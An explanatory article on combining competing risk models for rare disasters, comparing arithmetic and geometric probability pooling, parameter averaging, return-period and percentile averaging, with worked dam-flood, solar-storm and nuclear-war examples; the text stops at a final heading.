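# Combining risk models that disagree about a rare disaster: averaging probabilities, pooling parameters, and what an average can hide

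## What it means to combine models that disagree about a rare disaster

Combining risk models means turning several estimates of how likely an event is, each from a different method, into a single figure or decision. Earthquake engineers do this when they assess sites for nuclear plants, and insurers do it when they price hurricane cover. The event is called the *hazard*, and models that give different probabilities for the same hazard are *competing models*. For everyday events, the disagreement tends to resolve as outcomes arrive and people stop using the models that are repeatedly wrong. Rare disasters provide few outcomes or none, so people have to work with models that still disagree.

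The *annual probability* of a hazard is the chance that it occurs in a given year. Its *return period* is one divided by that probability, so a hazard with a 1% annual probability has a return period of 100 years. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that the chance of such a flood is 1% every year, whatever happened the year before, though many people think the phrase means that these floods come on a schedule. Partly because of this misunderstanding, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, prefer to publish probabilities. They warn that non-experts often interpret "a return period of 1,000 years" and "a probability of 0.001" differently.

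### Why counting fails

Records of rare disasters are too short to give a reliable annual probability by counting events and dividing by the number of years. For a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, that method would need a record many times longer than 10,000 years, during which nothing relevant had changed. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that catalogues of strong earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis often cover a few centuries, while fully checking the models would take thousands of years of data. Hurricane records are better but still too short. According to Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, insurers have at most 120 years of usable data on how often hurricanes strike, yet the British regulator requires them to arrange their business so that they become insolvent no more than once in 200 years.

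The problem is worse for new machines, which have hardly any record. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He noted that if the managers were right, no practical number of test flights could show it, because testers would see only an unbroken string of successes. The 24 successful missions before Challenger's last flight could not settle the matter either, because even with a true risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 79%. The evidence against the managers' estimate came from problems short of disaster, such as eroded seals and cracked turbine blades.

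Most estimates of rare hazards are based on events more common than the disaster itself, such as small earthquakes, near misses or the failures of single components. The model is the set of assumptions that connects those events to the disaster.

### Why competent models land so far apart

Competent people choose different assumptions, and a modest difference in assumptions becomes a large difference in probability for events far outside the data. For example, eruptions on the Sun cause magnetic storms, which can bring down power grids. The usual benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859, which was larger than any storm in the standard index of storm strength, which starts in 1957. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, Riley and Love (2017) modelled storm sizes with two standard curves. A power law, whose *tail* (the rare, extreme end of the distribution) thins out slowly, gave a 10.3% chance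 per decade of another storm that size, while a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail, gave 3.0%.

The estimated frequency of a rare disaster depends on more than the choice of curve. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver and colleagues, 2022) surveys published estimates for a Carrington-size storm. Under a power law, the return period is 49 years if the data start in 1957 and 97 years if they start in 1964. Two ways of fitting a lognormal curve to the same years of data give return periods of 88 and 278 years.

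In *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019) dropped the usual assumption that storms arrive at a constant rate and estimated a 0.92% chance of such a storm in the following decade. An earlier, widely reported estimate by Riley was about 12%, thirteen times as high. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the 12% figure, objected that the analysis assumed a power law without testing it. The gap is wider for more extreme storms, the ones people most want estimates for. For a storm about twice as strong, the two approaches give 0.0005% and 1.5%, a factor of 3,000.

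The published error ranges barely reflect this disagreement. Moriña and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 0.46% to 1.88%, and both of Riley and Love's best estimates lie outside it. Such an interval shows only how far the estimate might vary if the model is right.

How analysts treat an incomplete record can matter as much as the curve they fit to it. Rougier and colleagues estimated that super-eruptions, which throw out at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material, have a return period of 17,000 years. An earlier study had put it between 45,000 and 714,000 years. Their figures differ from earlier ones mainly because they allowed for eruptions missing from the geological record and for magnitudes rounded to whole numbers.

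### Chance and ignorance

Someone waiting at an unfamiliar bus stop with no timetable doesn't know how long the wait will be, both because traffic varies and because the bus might run every ten minutes or every hour. The traffic is an example of *chance variation* ("aleatory" uncertainty), the randomness that would remain if the right model were known. Not knowing the timetable is an example of *uncertainty about the model* ("epistemic" uncertainty), which means not knowing which model, or which value in it, is right. After a few mornings at the stop, the passenger will know how often the bus runs, but the wait will still vary with traffic.

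The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what one can find out. A passenger with a live traffic map would treat much of the traffic delay as ignorance too. A National Academies panel, reviewing guidance for earthquake-hazard studies, concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately lack of knowledge. The distinction is still useful for combining models because the two kinds of uncertainty behave differently over time. Traffic varies from day to day, but a passenger with the wrong timetable repeats the same mistake every morning.

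Risk analysts therefore use probability in two ways, as Zanetti describes. They use it for chance variation inside each model and for their degree of belief that each model is the correct one. That degree of belief is the model's *weight*, and the weights add up to one. Zanetti doubts that such thin evidence can support exact weights. Weights also don't cover what analysts have left out, knowingly or not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this incompleteness and lists it as a type of ignorance, along with competing models and uncertain input values.

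### Four models of one flood

In this example, four models describe a flood that would overtop a particular dam. Nobody has good reason to prefer one to another, so each gets a weight of one quarter. If the years are independent, the models compare as follows.

| Model | Annual probability | Return period | Chance of at least one such flood in 50 years | Chance of none in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
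| A | 1 in 100 | 100 years | 39% | 37% |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 4.9% | 90% |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.5% | 99% |
| D | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.05% | 99.9% |

A century without the flood would cast some doubt on Model A and would barely help anyone choose among the other three.

Feynman recorded a very similar spread in real estimates of the risk of failure for the space shuttle's main engines alone. An independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 reasonable. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA management 1 in 100,000. These are chances per mission, not per year. Feynman thought management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", so he would not have given the four estimates equal weight, and the equal weights for the dam are also a simplification.

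### Inputs, outputs or the decision

An analyst can combine such models at three points: before running them, after running them, or only when someone has to act.

Models' inputs can be combined when the models have the same form and differ only in their input values, but often the models differ in form too. Roussos and colleagues describe 13 hurricane models from the firm RMS. In some, a natural cycle causes periods of low hurricane activity in the Atlantic, so another could come. In others, the quiet 1970s and 1980s were caused by cooling from airborne particles, mostly volcanic, so these models predict no return to a cool phase. Because the two groups explain the quiet period differently, no intermediate input value would combine them.

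Analysts can combine the *outputs* of models with any internal structure. They run each model separately and then average the resulting probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the averaging rule. Earthquake engineers organise the work as a *logic tree*, in which each fork is a modelling choice and each branch has a weight. The weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it, so a path through a 0.6 branch and then a 0.5 branch has a weight of 0.3.

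Averaging outputs has a good reputation in ordinary forecasting, where forecasters soon learn who was right. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of work, with applications from retail to energy, and find that equal-weight averages are hard to beat. These averages do best when errors fall on opposite sides of the truth and cancel, but Wang and colleagues add that this rarely happens because forecasters tend to use overlapping data and similar methods.

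Models of rare disasters cannot be checked against a record of outcomes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop where 22 experts discussed catastrophic risks from AI, none of which has yet materialised. They favour keeping several models and averaging or comparing the results, but concede that nobody can show a model to be valid if it has never been tested against an outcome.

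Combining at the *decision* means keeping the models' probabilities separate and working out the best action under each one. Suppose a bigger spillway for the dam is worth its cost whenever the annual probability of the flood exceeds 1 in 200,000. All four models give a higher probability than that, so the spillway is worth building under each of them, and the thousandfold disagreement between A and D makes no difference. If the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000, the spillway is worth building under A and B but not under C and D, so the decision depends on how the disagreement is resolved.

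Jackson and colleagues consider it good news when models rank the actions the same way, even if their estimates are far apart. For cases where models disagree, Roussos and colleagues propose using a range of probabilities that widens as the stakes rise. The range for a dam above a city might then have to include Model A's estimate, while the insurer of one boathouse could use a narrower range. Roussos and colleagues object to averaging first because very different sets of models can have the same average, and a decision-maker who sees only the average cannot tell them apart.

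### Two meanings of "pooling the parameters"

Parameters are the input values needed to run a model. People use "pooling" for two operations that can give quite different answers. In *parameter averaging*, the analyst averages the competing values and runs the model once on the result. In *parameter pooling*, the analyst combines the competing values into a distribution and runs the model across all of it, so that each value produces its own output.

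A standard formula from seismology shows the difference between parameter averaging and parameter pooling. It puts the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* in a region at 10^(*a* − *bm*), where *a* and *b* are constants for that region. Zanetti gives 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 as an example of competing values for *b*. If *a* is 4 and *m* is 7, parameter averaging sets *b* to 1.0 and gives 10^(−3), or 1 in 1,000 a year. Parameter pooling runs all three values and gives 1 in 200, 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 5,000, each with its weight, so it includes the 1-in-200 case that averaging leaves out.

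Models with dozens of uncertain inputs have too many combinations to list, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a value for each input at random from its distribution, run the model, record the result and repeat, often thousands of times. PNNL, a US national laboratory, used two nested loops to study cracking in welds. The outer loop draws the quantities that analysts do not know, and for each draw the inner loop simulates chance variation. Each pass of the outer loop gives one complete candidate answer, which keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate. Drawing each input independently assumes that the inputs are unrelated, which is often a poor assumption. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models make it, even though an AI system good at one step of a cyberattack is likely to be good at the others.

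### False security

A combined figure gives *false security* when it makes a danger look smaller than the models warrant. One way this can happen is that the figure is too low for its use. A low estimate can serve for ranking repairs, but Jackson and colleagues observe that setting a limit on risk may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates. Reusing the low estimate to set a limit does harm even if nobody has miscalculated.

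The averaged probability may also be right for a single event and still hide the chance that many failures happen together. Suppose the owner of fifty dams uses one averaged probability for each of them. If Model A turns out to be correct, it is correct for every dam, so all fifty are bad at once. This is *systemic risk*, the risk that many things fail together because they share a cause or a mistaken assumption.

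## Averaging the probabilities: arithmetic or geometric mean

The simplest way to combine the four flood models' probabilities is to average them, which gives 0.28% a year, or 1 in 360. This is the *arithmetic pool* (also "linear pool"), the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities, here with equal weights. The median, halfway between the middle two probabilities, is 0.055%, or 1 in 1,800. The *geometric pool* (also "logarithmic pool") multiplies the models' odds together and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,150. The arithmetic pool is almost nine times the geometric pool, even though both use the same models and weights.

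Model A, the most pessimistic, accounts for 90% of the arithmetic pool. Its 1% probability, times its weight of a quarter, contributes 0.25 percentage points, and the other three models together add less than 0.03. The table shows how each figure changes when the models at either end change.

| Rule | All four models | Model A left out | Model D lowered to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 1 in 360 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 360 |
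| Median | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Geometric pool | 1 in 3,150 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 31,500 |

Leaving out Model A cuts the arithmetic pool by a factor of 7.5. Dividing Model D's probability by ten thousand has no visible effect on the arithmetic pool, but it divides the geometric pool by ten. If Model D's probability were exactly zero, the geometric pool would be zero regardless of the other three. Anyone using the arithmetic pool therefore needs a good reason to give Model A a quarter of the weight, and the same goes for Model D in the geometric pool.

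### If exactly one model is right

The arithmetic pool follows from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of several possibilities holds. To get the probability of an event, multiply the probability of each possibility by the probability of the event under it, then add the results. Here the possibilities are "Model A is right", "Model B is right" and so on, and the weights are their probabilities:

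P(flood) = ¼ × 0.01 + ¼ × 0.001 + ¼ × 0.0001 + ¼ × 0.00001 = 0.0027775

If each of the four models were true of a different 100,000 dams, then in an average year the Model A dams would have 1,000 floods, the Model B dams 100, the Model C dams 10 and the Model D dams 1. That makes 1,111 floods among 400,000 dams, so someone who owns one of these dams but doesn't know which kind it is faces an annual risk of 0.28%.

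If each flood costs $1 billion, an insurer covering all 400,000 dams can expect claims of $1,111 billion a year. Premiums set by the arithmetic pool would cover that exactly, while those set by the geometric pool would bring in about $127 billion.

In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen argues that arithmetic averaging is the right rule for someone who believes that one model is roughly correct, can't tell which, and learns nothing more from the others. Mennen also argues that probability is the natural scale for decisions, because expected losses rise in proportion to it.

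The derivation assumes that the right model is on the list. If all four are wrong, the sum lacks a term and could be too high or too low. The derivation also needs defensible weights, because the pool can never fall below any one model's probability times its weight. A model that gives 1 in 100 keeps the pool above 1 in 10,000 even with a weight of only 1%, so a small weight on a model with a high probability matters a great deal. Choosing weights when there is no record of disasters is a separate problem.

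### Averaging the evidence

The geometric pool works on odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). To pool, raise each model's odds to the power of its weight and multiply the results together:

pooled odds = odds_A^(w_A) × odds_B^(w_B) × odds_C^(w_C) × odds_D^(w_D)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them back into a probability. For the dam, the four models give odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 999, 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 99,999, and the fourth root of their product is about 1 to 3,150. The calculation is easier to follow in powers of ten. The exponents are roughly −2, −3, −4 and −5, their average is −3.5, and 10^(−3.5) is about 1 in 3,160.

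Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give a reason to average logarithms. Under Bayes' rule, people revise a probability by multiplying the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a person's log odds are a starting value plus the evidence that person has seen. If everyone began from the same starting value, averaging their log odds averages their evidence.

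Averaging people's beliefs can give a different result from combining their evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people estimating a coin's bias, who both start with no preference among the possible biases. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, so together they have 100 heads in 200 tosses. Pooling their beliefs geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, which correctly centers on a fair coin but reflects only half as much data. Pooling arithmetically does worse, because the result has two peaks, near 70% and 30%, although the combined data point to 50%.

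With fifty people, the geometric pool counts each person's data at one fiftieth of its strength. Multiplying the beliefs together without taking the fiftieth root would count all the data at full strength, but anyone who pooled twice with the same person would count that person's data twice.

In the coin example, suppose the two people pool only their probabilities that the next toss lands heads, about 70% for one and 30% for the other. The arithmetic mean is 50%, and geometric pooling of their full beliefs about the coin's bias implies the same figure. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the two methods agree in this way for a wide family of starting beliefs whenever the two samples are the same size. So an argument for pooling geometrically over a set of hypotheses can also be an argument for arithmetically averaging the single probabilities derived from them, such as risk figures.

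### The well-informed low estimate

People who prefer the geometric pool often complain that the arithmetic pool wastes what an insider knows. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, while an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic pool is 5.05%. If the insider lowers that estimate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic pool barely changes, to 5.005%, while the geometric pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

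In the discussion under Mennen's essay, a reader built a simulation in which the geometric pool did better than the arithmetic one over a wide range of settings. The forecasters all watch the same story unfold, but each stops at a random moment and reports a probability. Those who stop later know more, and their probabilities tend to be nearer to 0 or 100%, so an extreme probability is a sign of good information. Mennen accepted this as a case for averaging log odds.

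Extreme figures can also come from ignorance. In an example from Mennen, someone is about to toss a coin 20 times, and two experts give probabilities for one particular sequence of heads and tails. The first has no special information and gives it the same chance as any other sequence, about 1 in a million. The second gives it 10%, a figure nobody would give without a reason. The geometric pool is about 0.03%, far closer to the uninformed expert's figure.

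For models of rare disasters, the second situation is a real worry. Model D might give 1 in 100,000 because its builders know something about the river that the others don't, or because they left out a way for the river to flood, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Mennen adds that a careless high estimate can do only limited damage to an arithmetic mean of many estimates, since no probability exceeds 100%, but that log odds have no limit in either direction, so a single careless source can shift the geometric pool by any amount.

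### Pooling before or after new evidence

Neyman and Roughgarden note that the geometric pool, unlike the arithmetic pool, is *externally Bayesian*. This means that when everyone agrees on how strong a new piece of evidence is, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Any sensible rule seems like it should have this property, and many people consider it the main theoretical argument for the geometric pool.

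For the flood models, the arithmetic pool depends on whether updating comes before or after pooling. Suppose the weather service issues a warning that is 100 times as likely before a year with an overtopping flood as before a year without one. Updating each model separately raises Model A from 1% to about 50%, Model B to 9%, Model C to 1% and Model D to 0.1%, and the arithmetic pool of these is 15%. Pooling the original probabilities first gives 0.28%, which updates to 22%. The geometric pool is 3.1% in either order.

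But the calculation that gave 15% kept the weights fixed, which is a mistake if exactly one model is right. Floods are more common under Model A, so flood warnings are too, and the warning was about twice as likely under Model A as under Model D. Bayes' rule therefore raises Model A's weight from 25% to 39% and lowers the others to around 20% each. With the new weights, the arithmetic pool of the updated probabilities is 22%, the same as before. The arithmetic pool's lack of external Bayesianity is a drawback only when the weights have to stay fixed, for instance because they describe how much an organisation trusts certain people in general. For competing models, the weights are beliefs about which model is right, so they should change with the evidence.

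### Adding up the ways it can happen

The arithmetic pool has its own formal advantage, since its probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive events add up to 100%. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic pool gives each event a third. The geometric pool gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%.

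A reader objected that one can simply scale up the three figures so that they sum to 100%. Mennen replied that the answer for A then depends on which other outcomes the experts were asked about. It is 32.5% if they gave a probability only for A, and 33.3% if they also gave probabilities for B and C. Pettigrew and Weisberg likewise note that the geometric pool has a definite value only once the list of outcomes is fixed.

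The gap between 32.5% and 33.3% is small, but such gaps can be large for rare hazards. Suppose two models agree that a dam has a 1.01% chance of overtopping in a year, but disagree about the cause. One gives 1% to snowmelt and 0.01% to storms, and the other reverses these figures. The geometric pool for the whole event is 1.01%, as it should be when the models agree. If the analyst pools each cause separately, the result is about 0.1% for each, and the total drops to 0.2%. Rescaling doesn't help, because nearly all of the missing probability goes to "no flood". The arithmetic pool gives 1.01% either way.

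This is a practical problem with the geometric pool, because engineers routinely calculate the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of separate causes. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the pooled probability can be five times smaller than the estimate from every model.

### Why no rule works on the numbers alone

Ann, Bob and Carol are each dealt one card from a shuffled jack, queen and king, and the highest card wins. Ann and Bob each look at their own card and privately write down the chance that Carol wins. If both write 50%, any average of their answers is 50%, but Carol is certain to win, because Ann or Bob would have written 0% if either held the king. If Ann had written 0% and Bob 50%, the right answer would have been 0%, which the geometric pool gives, while the arithmetic pool gives 25%.

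Averages also fail when people hold separate pieces of evidence. In Mennen's example, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each found 3 to 1 evidence against the event, which combines to 9 to 1, so the right figure is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right figure would be 50%. Both pooling rules return 25% in each case, because both experts report 25%.

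In a comment on the same essay, a reader offered a lottery as a counterexample to arithmetic averaging. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one puts it at 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believes it should buy tickets. A reply used the same numbers in a case where the lone high estimate is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10.

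The choice between the pools depends on how the estimates arose. If they come from models that exclude one another, and each probability is what would hold if that model were true, the arithmetic pool follows from the rules of probability. If they come from people who have each weighed all the arguments but have seen different evidence, the geometric pool is often the better guess. A hydrologist who favours Model C but thinks Model A possible will already have raised her estimate to allow for Model A, whereas Model C includes no such allowance. Combining her estimate with a colleague's may therefore require a different pool from combining Model C with Model A, even if the numbers are the same.

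### What tests on real forecasts have found

Forecasting researchers have compared the rules on questions with known answers, using two scores for which lower is better. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

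Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events to test their rule, which takes the geometric pool and then pushes it towards 0 or 100%, a step known as *extremizing*. The rule beat several widely used ones, including the mean and the median, and the plain geometric pool also beat the mean and the median. The extremized rule performed well even though, as the review *Aggregating forecasts* points out, the data didn't fit its statistical assumptions.

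A later comparison used 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A typical one had 78 forecasters. The comparison scored each rule twice, once giving recent forecasts more weight and once weighting all forecasts equally.

| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted up | Log, recent forecasts weighted up | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
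| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool ranks first in every column, but weighting mattered more than the choice of pool. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the arithmetic pool's Brier score by 0.016, while switching from the arithmetic to the geometric pool improved the score by 0.006 to 0.008. On a more recent batch of 330 questions, the gap between the two pools shrank to 0.004.

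Evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 forecasters built on language models into 16 overlapping groups and checked how often a pair of weaker forecasters could match the strongest in its group on the Brier score. With equal weights, 70 of 1,121 pairs did so using the arithmetic pool and 52 using the geometric pool. More pairs came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's score with the geometric pool (375) than with the arithmetic pool (345).

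Fitting the weights to past outcomes shifted the result considerably in favour of averaging probabilities, which then matched the strongest forecaster for 315 pairs, compared with 84 for averaging log odds. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so the rule could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues fitted the weights on around 500 or more resolved questions in each group.

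The choice of score doesn't settle which mean to use either. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the arithmetic pool matches the Brier score and the geometric pool matches the log score. An adviser who must give one forecast, and wants the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random, should use the pool that matches the score being applied. But both scores are *proper*, which means that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that exactly one of the four flood models is right, and that each is equally likely to be, believes the chance of a flood is 0.28% and should report that under either score.

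### Extremizing and rare events

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why pushing an average outwards can improve it. Their formula turns a pooled probability *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

which is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. With *a* above 1, a 70% forecast goes up and a 30% forecast goes down.

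One reason is that the probability scale has ends. If the best available estimate is 99%, people who misjudge it can be only one point too high but many points too low, so their mean falls below 99%. The median doesn't have this problem. The other reason, which affects every kind of average, is that careful forecasters know they are missing information and shade their answers towards 50%. If everyone in a crowd says 60%, each for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

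*Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best value of the power *a* for the geopolitical data lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Applying the lower value to the geometric pool of the four flood models gives an annual probability of 1 in 11,500. Applying the upper value gives about 1 in 52 trillion, whereas the most optimistic of the four models gives 1 in 100,000.

The formula breaks down here because it treats 50% as the answer of someone who knows nothing. Baron and colleagues assume that forecasters shrink their estimates towards 50%, which is reasonable for a question like whether a party will win an election, but flood modellers don't start from a 50% chance that a dam will overtop next year.

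The gain from extremizing is doubtful even for ordinary questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the method adds a parameter that someone has to choose. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 improved the geometric pool's Brier score by 0.001 but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386. Baron and colleagues themselves found that the best power was below 1 for some groups, whose forecasts were already too extreme.

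### Why these tests say little about rare disasters

The Metaculus comparison used probabilities from 1% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, but three of the four flood models give probabilities below 1%. The two pools also tend to be close on ordinary questions, whereas for the dam they differ by a factor of nine. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic pool is 35% and the geometric pool 31%, and it would take many hurricanes to show which was better.

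The Brier score is barely affected by a difference like that. Suppose the true annual probability is 0.28% and a forecaster reports 0.032%. On average, the error adds the square of the difference to the score, about 0.000006. The gap between the two pools' scores on Metaculus was a thousand times larger. A rule could therefore score best in every comparison of this kind and still understate rare disasters ninefold.

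The log score is more sensitive, but it can penalise a low estimate only when a disaster happens. If the arithmetic pool for the dam is right, there is still a 76% chance of no flood in a century, in which case the geometric pool's lower estimate would get the better score despite being too low.

The tests also averaged a different kind of forecast, an overall judgement from a person or from a language model answering as a person would. Nobody has run a comparable test on hundreds of sets of competing hazard models. The tests do support using the geometric pool to combine several experts' judgements about a fairly common event when there is no record good enough to fit weights.

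### Four estimates of nuclear war

Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019), wanted an annual probability of nuclear war and had four estimates to work with.

| Source | Annual probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record | 1.40% | One wartime use in the 74 years since the weapons appeared |
| Lugar survey of experts, 2005 | 2.21% | Median answer of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years |
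| Global Catastrophic Risk survey, 2008 | 0.39% | Chance by 2100 of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people |
| Good Judgment Inc. forecasters, 2018 | 0.40% | A 1% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021 |

She took the arithmetic mean, which is 1.10%. The geometric pool is 0.84%. The two differ by a factor of only 1.3 because the estimates lie within a factor of six of one another.

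Rodriguez gave reasons to distrust each input. When the United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, no other country had any, so it didn't have to fear retaliation. The ten years in the Lugar question passed without an attack. The forecasters were thinking about a short period with particular leaders in power. The four figures don't describe the same event, since one covers only wars with a million deaths and another covers any state attack that kills one person. She wrote in a footnote that formal Bayesian updating would have been better than a simple average, but that she didn't have time for it.

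These estimates are also not competing models in the strict sense. Two surveys, a panel of forecasters and a count of past events can all be partly right, and the people who answered the surveys presumably knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the estimates share some evidence. The law of total probability doesn't apply to them as it does to the flood models, and the case for the geometric pool is stronger here than it was for the dam. With these inputs, though, correcting any of the problems that Rodriguez listed could easily change the answer by more than the choice of mean does.

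Rodriguez's estimates for a war between the United States and Russia vary more widely, by a factor of 90. One analysis of near misses, which covered only accidental war, had a median of 0.9% a year. A 2015 survey of national security experts implied 0.24%, and the forecasters' answers implied 0.01%. The arithmetic mean, which Rodriguez published, is 0.38%, about three times the geometric mean of 0.13%. The same choice of mean once determined the headline figure of a forecast of catastrophe from AI.

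A reader suggested using a geometric mean because people care about getting the order of magnitude right, and asked whether the forecasters, who had the best track record, should get more weight. Doubling their weight to one half would lower the arithmetic mean from 0.38% to 0.29% and the geometric mean from 0.13% to 0.07%.

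## Averaging return periods, loss levels and percentiles

Averaging return periods can give a very different result from averaging annual probabilities, even with the same inputs and weights. The four flood models' return periods average 27,775 years, while their annual probabilities average 1 in 360, which makes the flood 77 times as likely. People may be tempted to average return periods because they are easier to read than very small probabilities.

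Model D, which has the longest return period, accounts for 90% of the mean return period. As an annual probability, 27,775 years is 0.0036%, which is lower than three of the four models' estimates. Averaging return periods and converting back gives the *harmonic mean* of the probabilities. This is weighted towards the smallest of them, so it understates the risk relative to the arithmetic pool whenever the models disagree. A geometric mean gives the same answer whether it is taken over the probabilities or the return periods.

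If each model were true of a quarter of all dams, 27,775 years would be the average wait for a dam's first flood. The very long waits at the Model D dams raise the average that high, even though half of all dams would have flooded within about 1,700 years. Someone who needs a yearly risk should average the probabilities first, then convert the result into a return period.

### Losses at a fixed return period

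Insurers face the same choice when they combine loss estimates. A catastrophe model gives an insurer a curve that links each size of loss to the chance of exceeding it in a year. An analyst with two such curves can fix the probability and average the losses, which the industry calls severity blending, or fix the loss and average the probabilities, which it calls frequency blending.

Suppose an insurer wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and two models put the 1-in-200-year loss at $100 million and $500 million. Severity blending averages the two losses and gives $300 million. If doubling a loss cuts its probability to a quarter in both models, the chance of losing more than $300 million is 1 in 1,800 under the first model and 1 in 72 under the second. The mean of those probabilities is about 1 in 138, so $300 million falls short of the 1-in-200 standard. Frequency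 blending, which averages the probabilities instead of the losses, gives $361 million.

Frequency blending can instead give the lower figure when losses have a very heavy tail. If doubling a loss cuts its probability by only 29%, frequency blending gives $262 million, while severity blending still gives $300 million. But a tail that heavy implies an infinite average loss, which no premium could cover.

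### Averaging percentiles

Severity blending is a form of *percentile averaging*. The 95th percentile of a distribution is the value below which 95% of it lies, and the 1-in-200-year loss is the 99.5th percentile of yearly losses. To average percentiles, an analyst takes the mean of the models' 95th percentiles and does the same at every other percentile, and the means make up a new distribution. The arithmetic pool instead averages the models' probabilities of exceeding each loss level. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) calls percentile averaging horizontal and the arithmetic pool vertical, because those are the directions in which they average the curves on a graph of probability against value.

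Suppose two models describe a river's highest level each year, in metres above a marker. Both give a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the low model has a mean of 0 and the high model a mean of 6. Nobody has reason to prefer either model. The top of the town's flood wall is 6 metres above the marker.

The chance that the river tops the wall in a given year is about 1 in a billion under the low model and 50% under the high model, so the average probability is 25%. Averaging the two models' percentiles gives a very different answer.

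| Percentile | Low model | High model | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.64 m | 4.36 m | 1.36 m |
| 50th | 0 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 95th | 1.64 m | 7.64 m | 4.64 m |
| 99.87th | 3 m | 9 m | 6 m |

The averaged percentiles form another normal distribution, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Wang and colleagues explain that if all the models' distributions belong to one family of this kind, averaging their percentiles gives a member of the same family with averaged parameters. The wall is now three standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of topping it is 0.13%, about 185 times lower than 25%.

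That distribution would be hard to defend to either modeller. It puts 90% of its probability between 1.36 and 4.64 metres, but if either model is right, the river peaks in that range in about 9% of years. The arithmetic pool's 90% range runs from −1.28 to 7.28 metres and includes most of what either model predicts.

### Why the disagreement disappears

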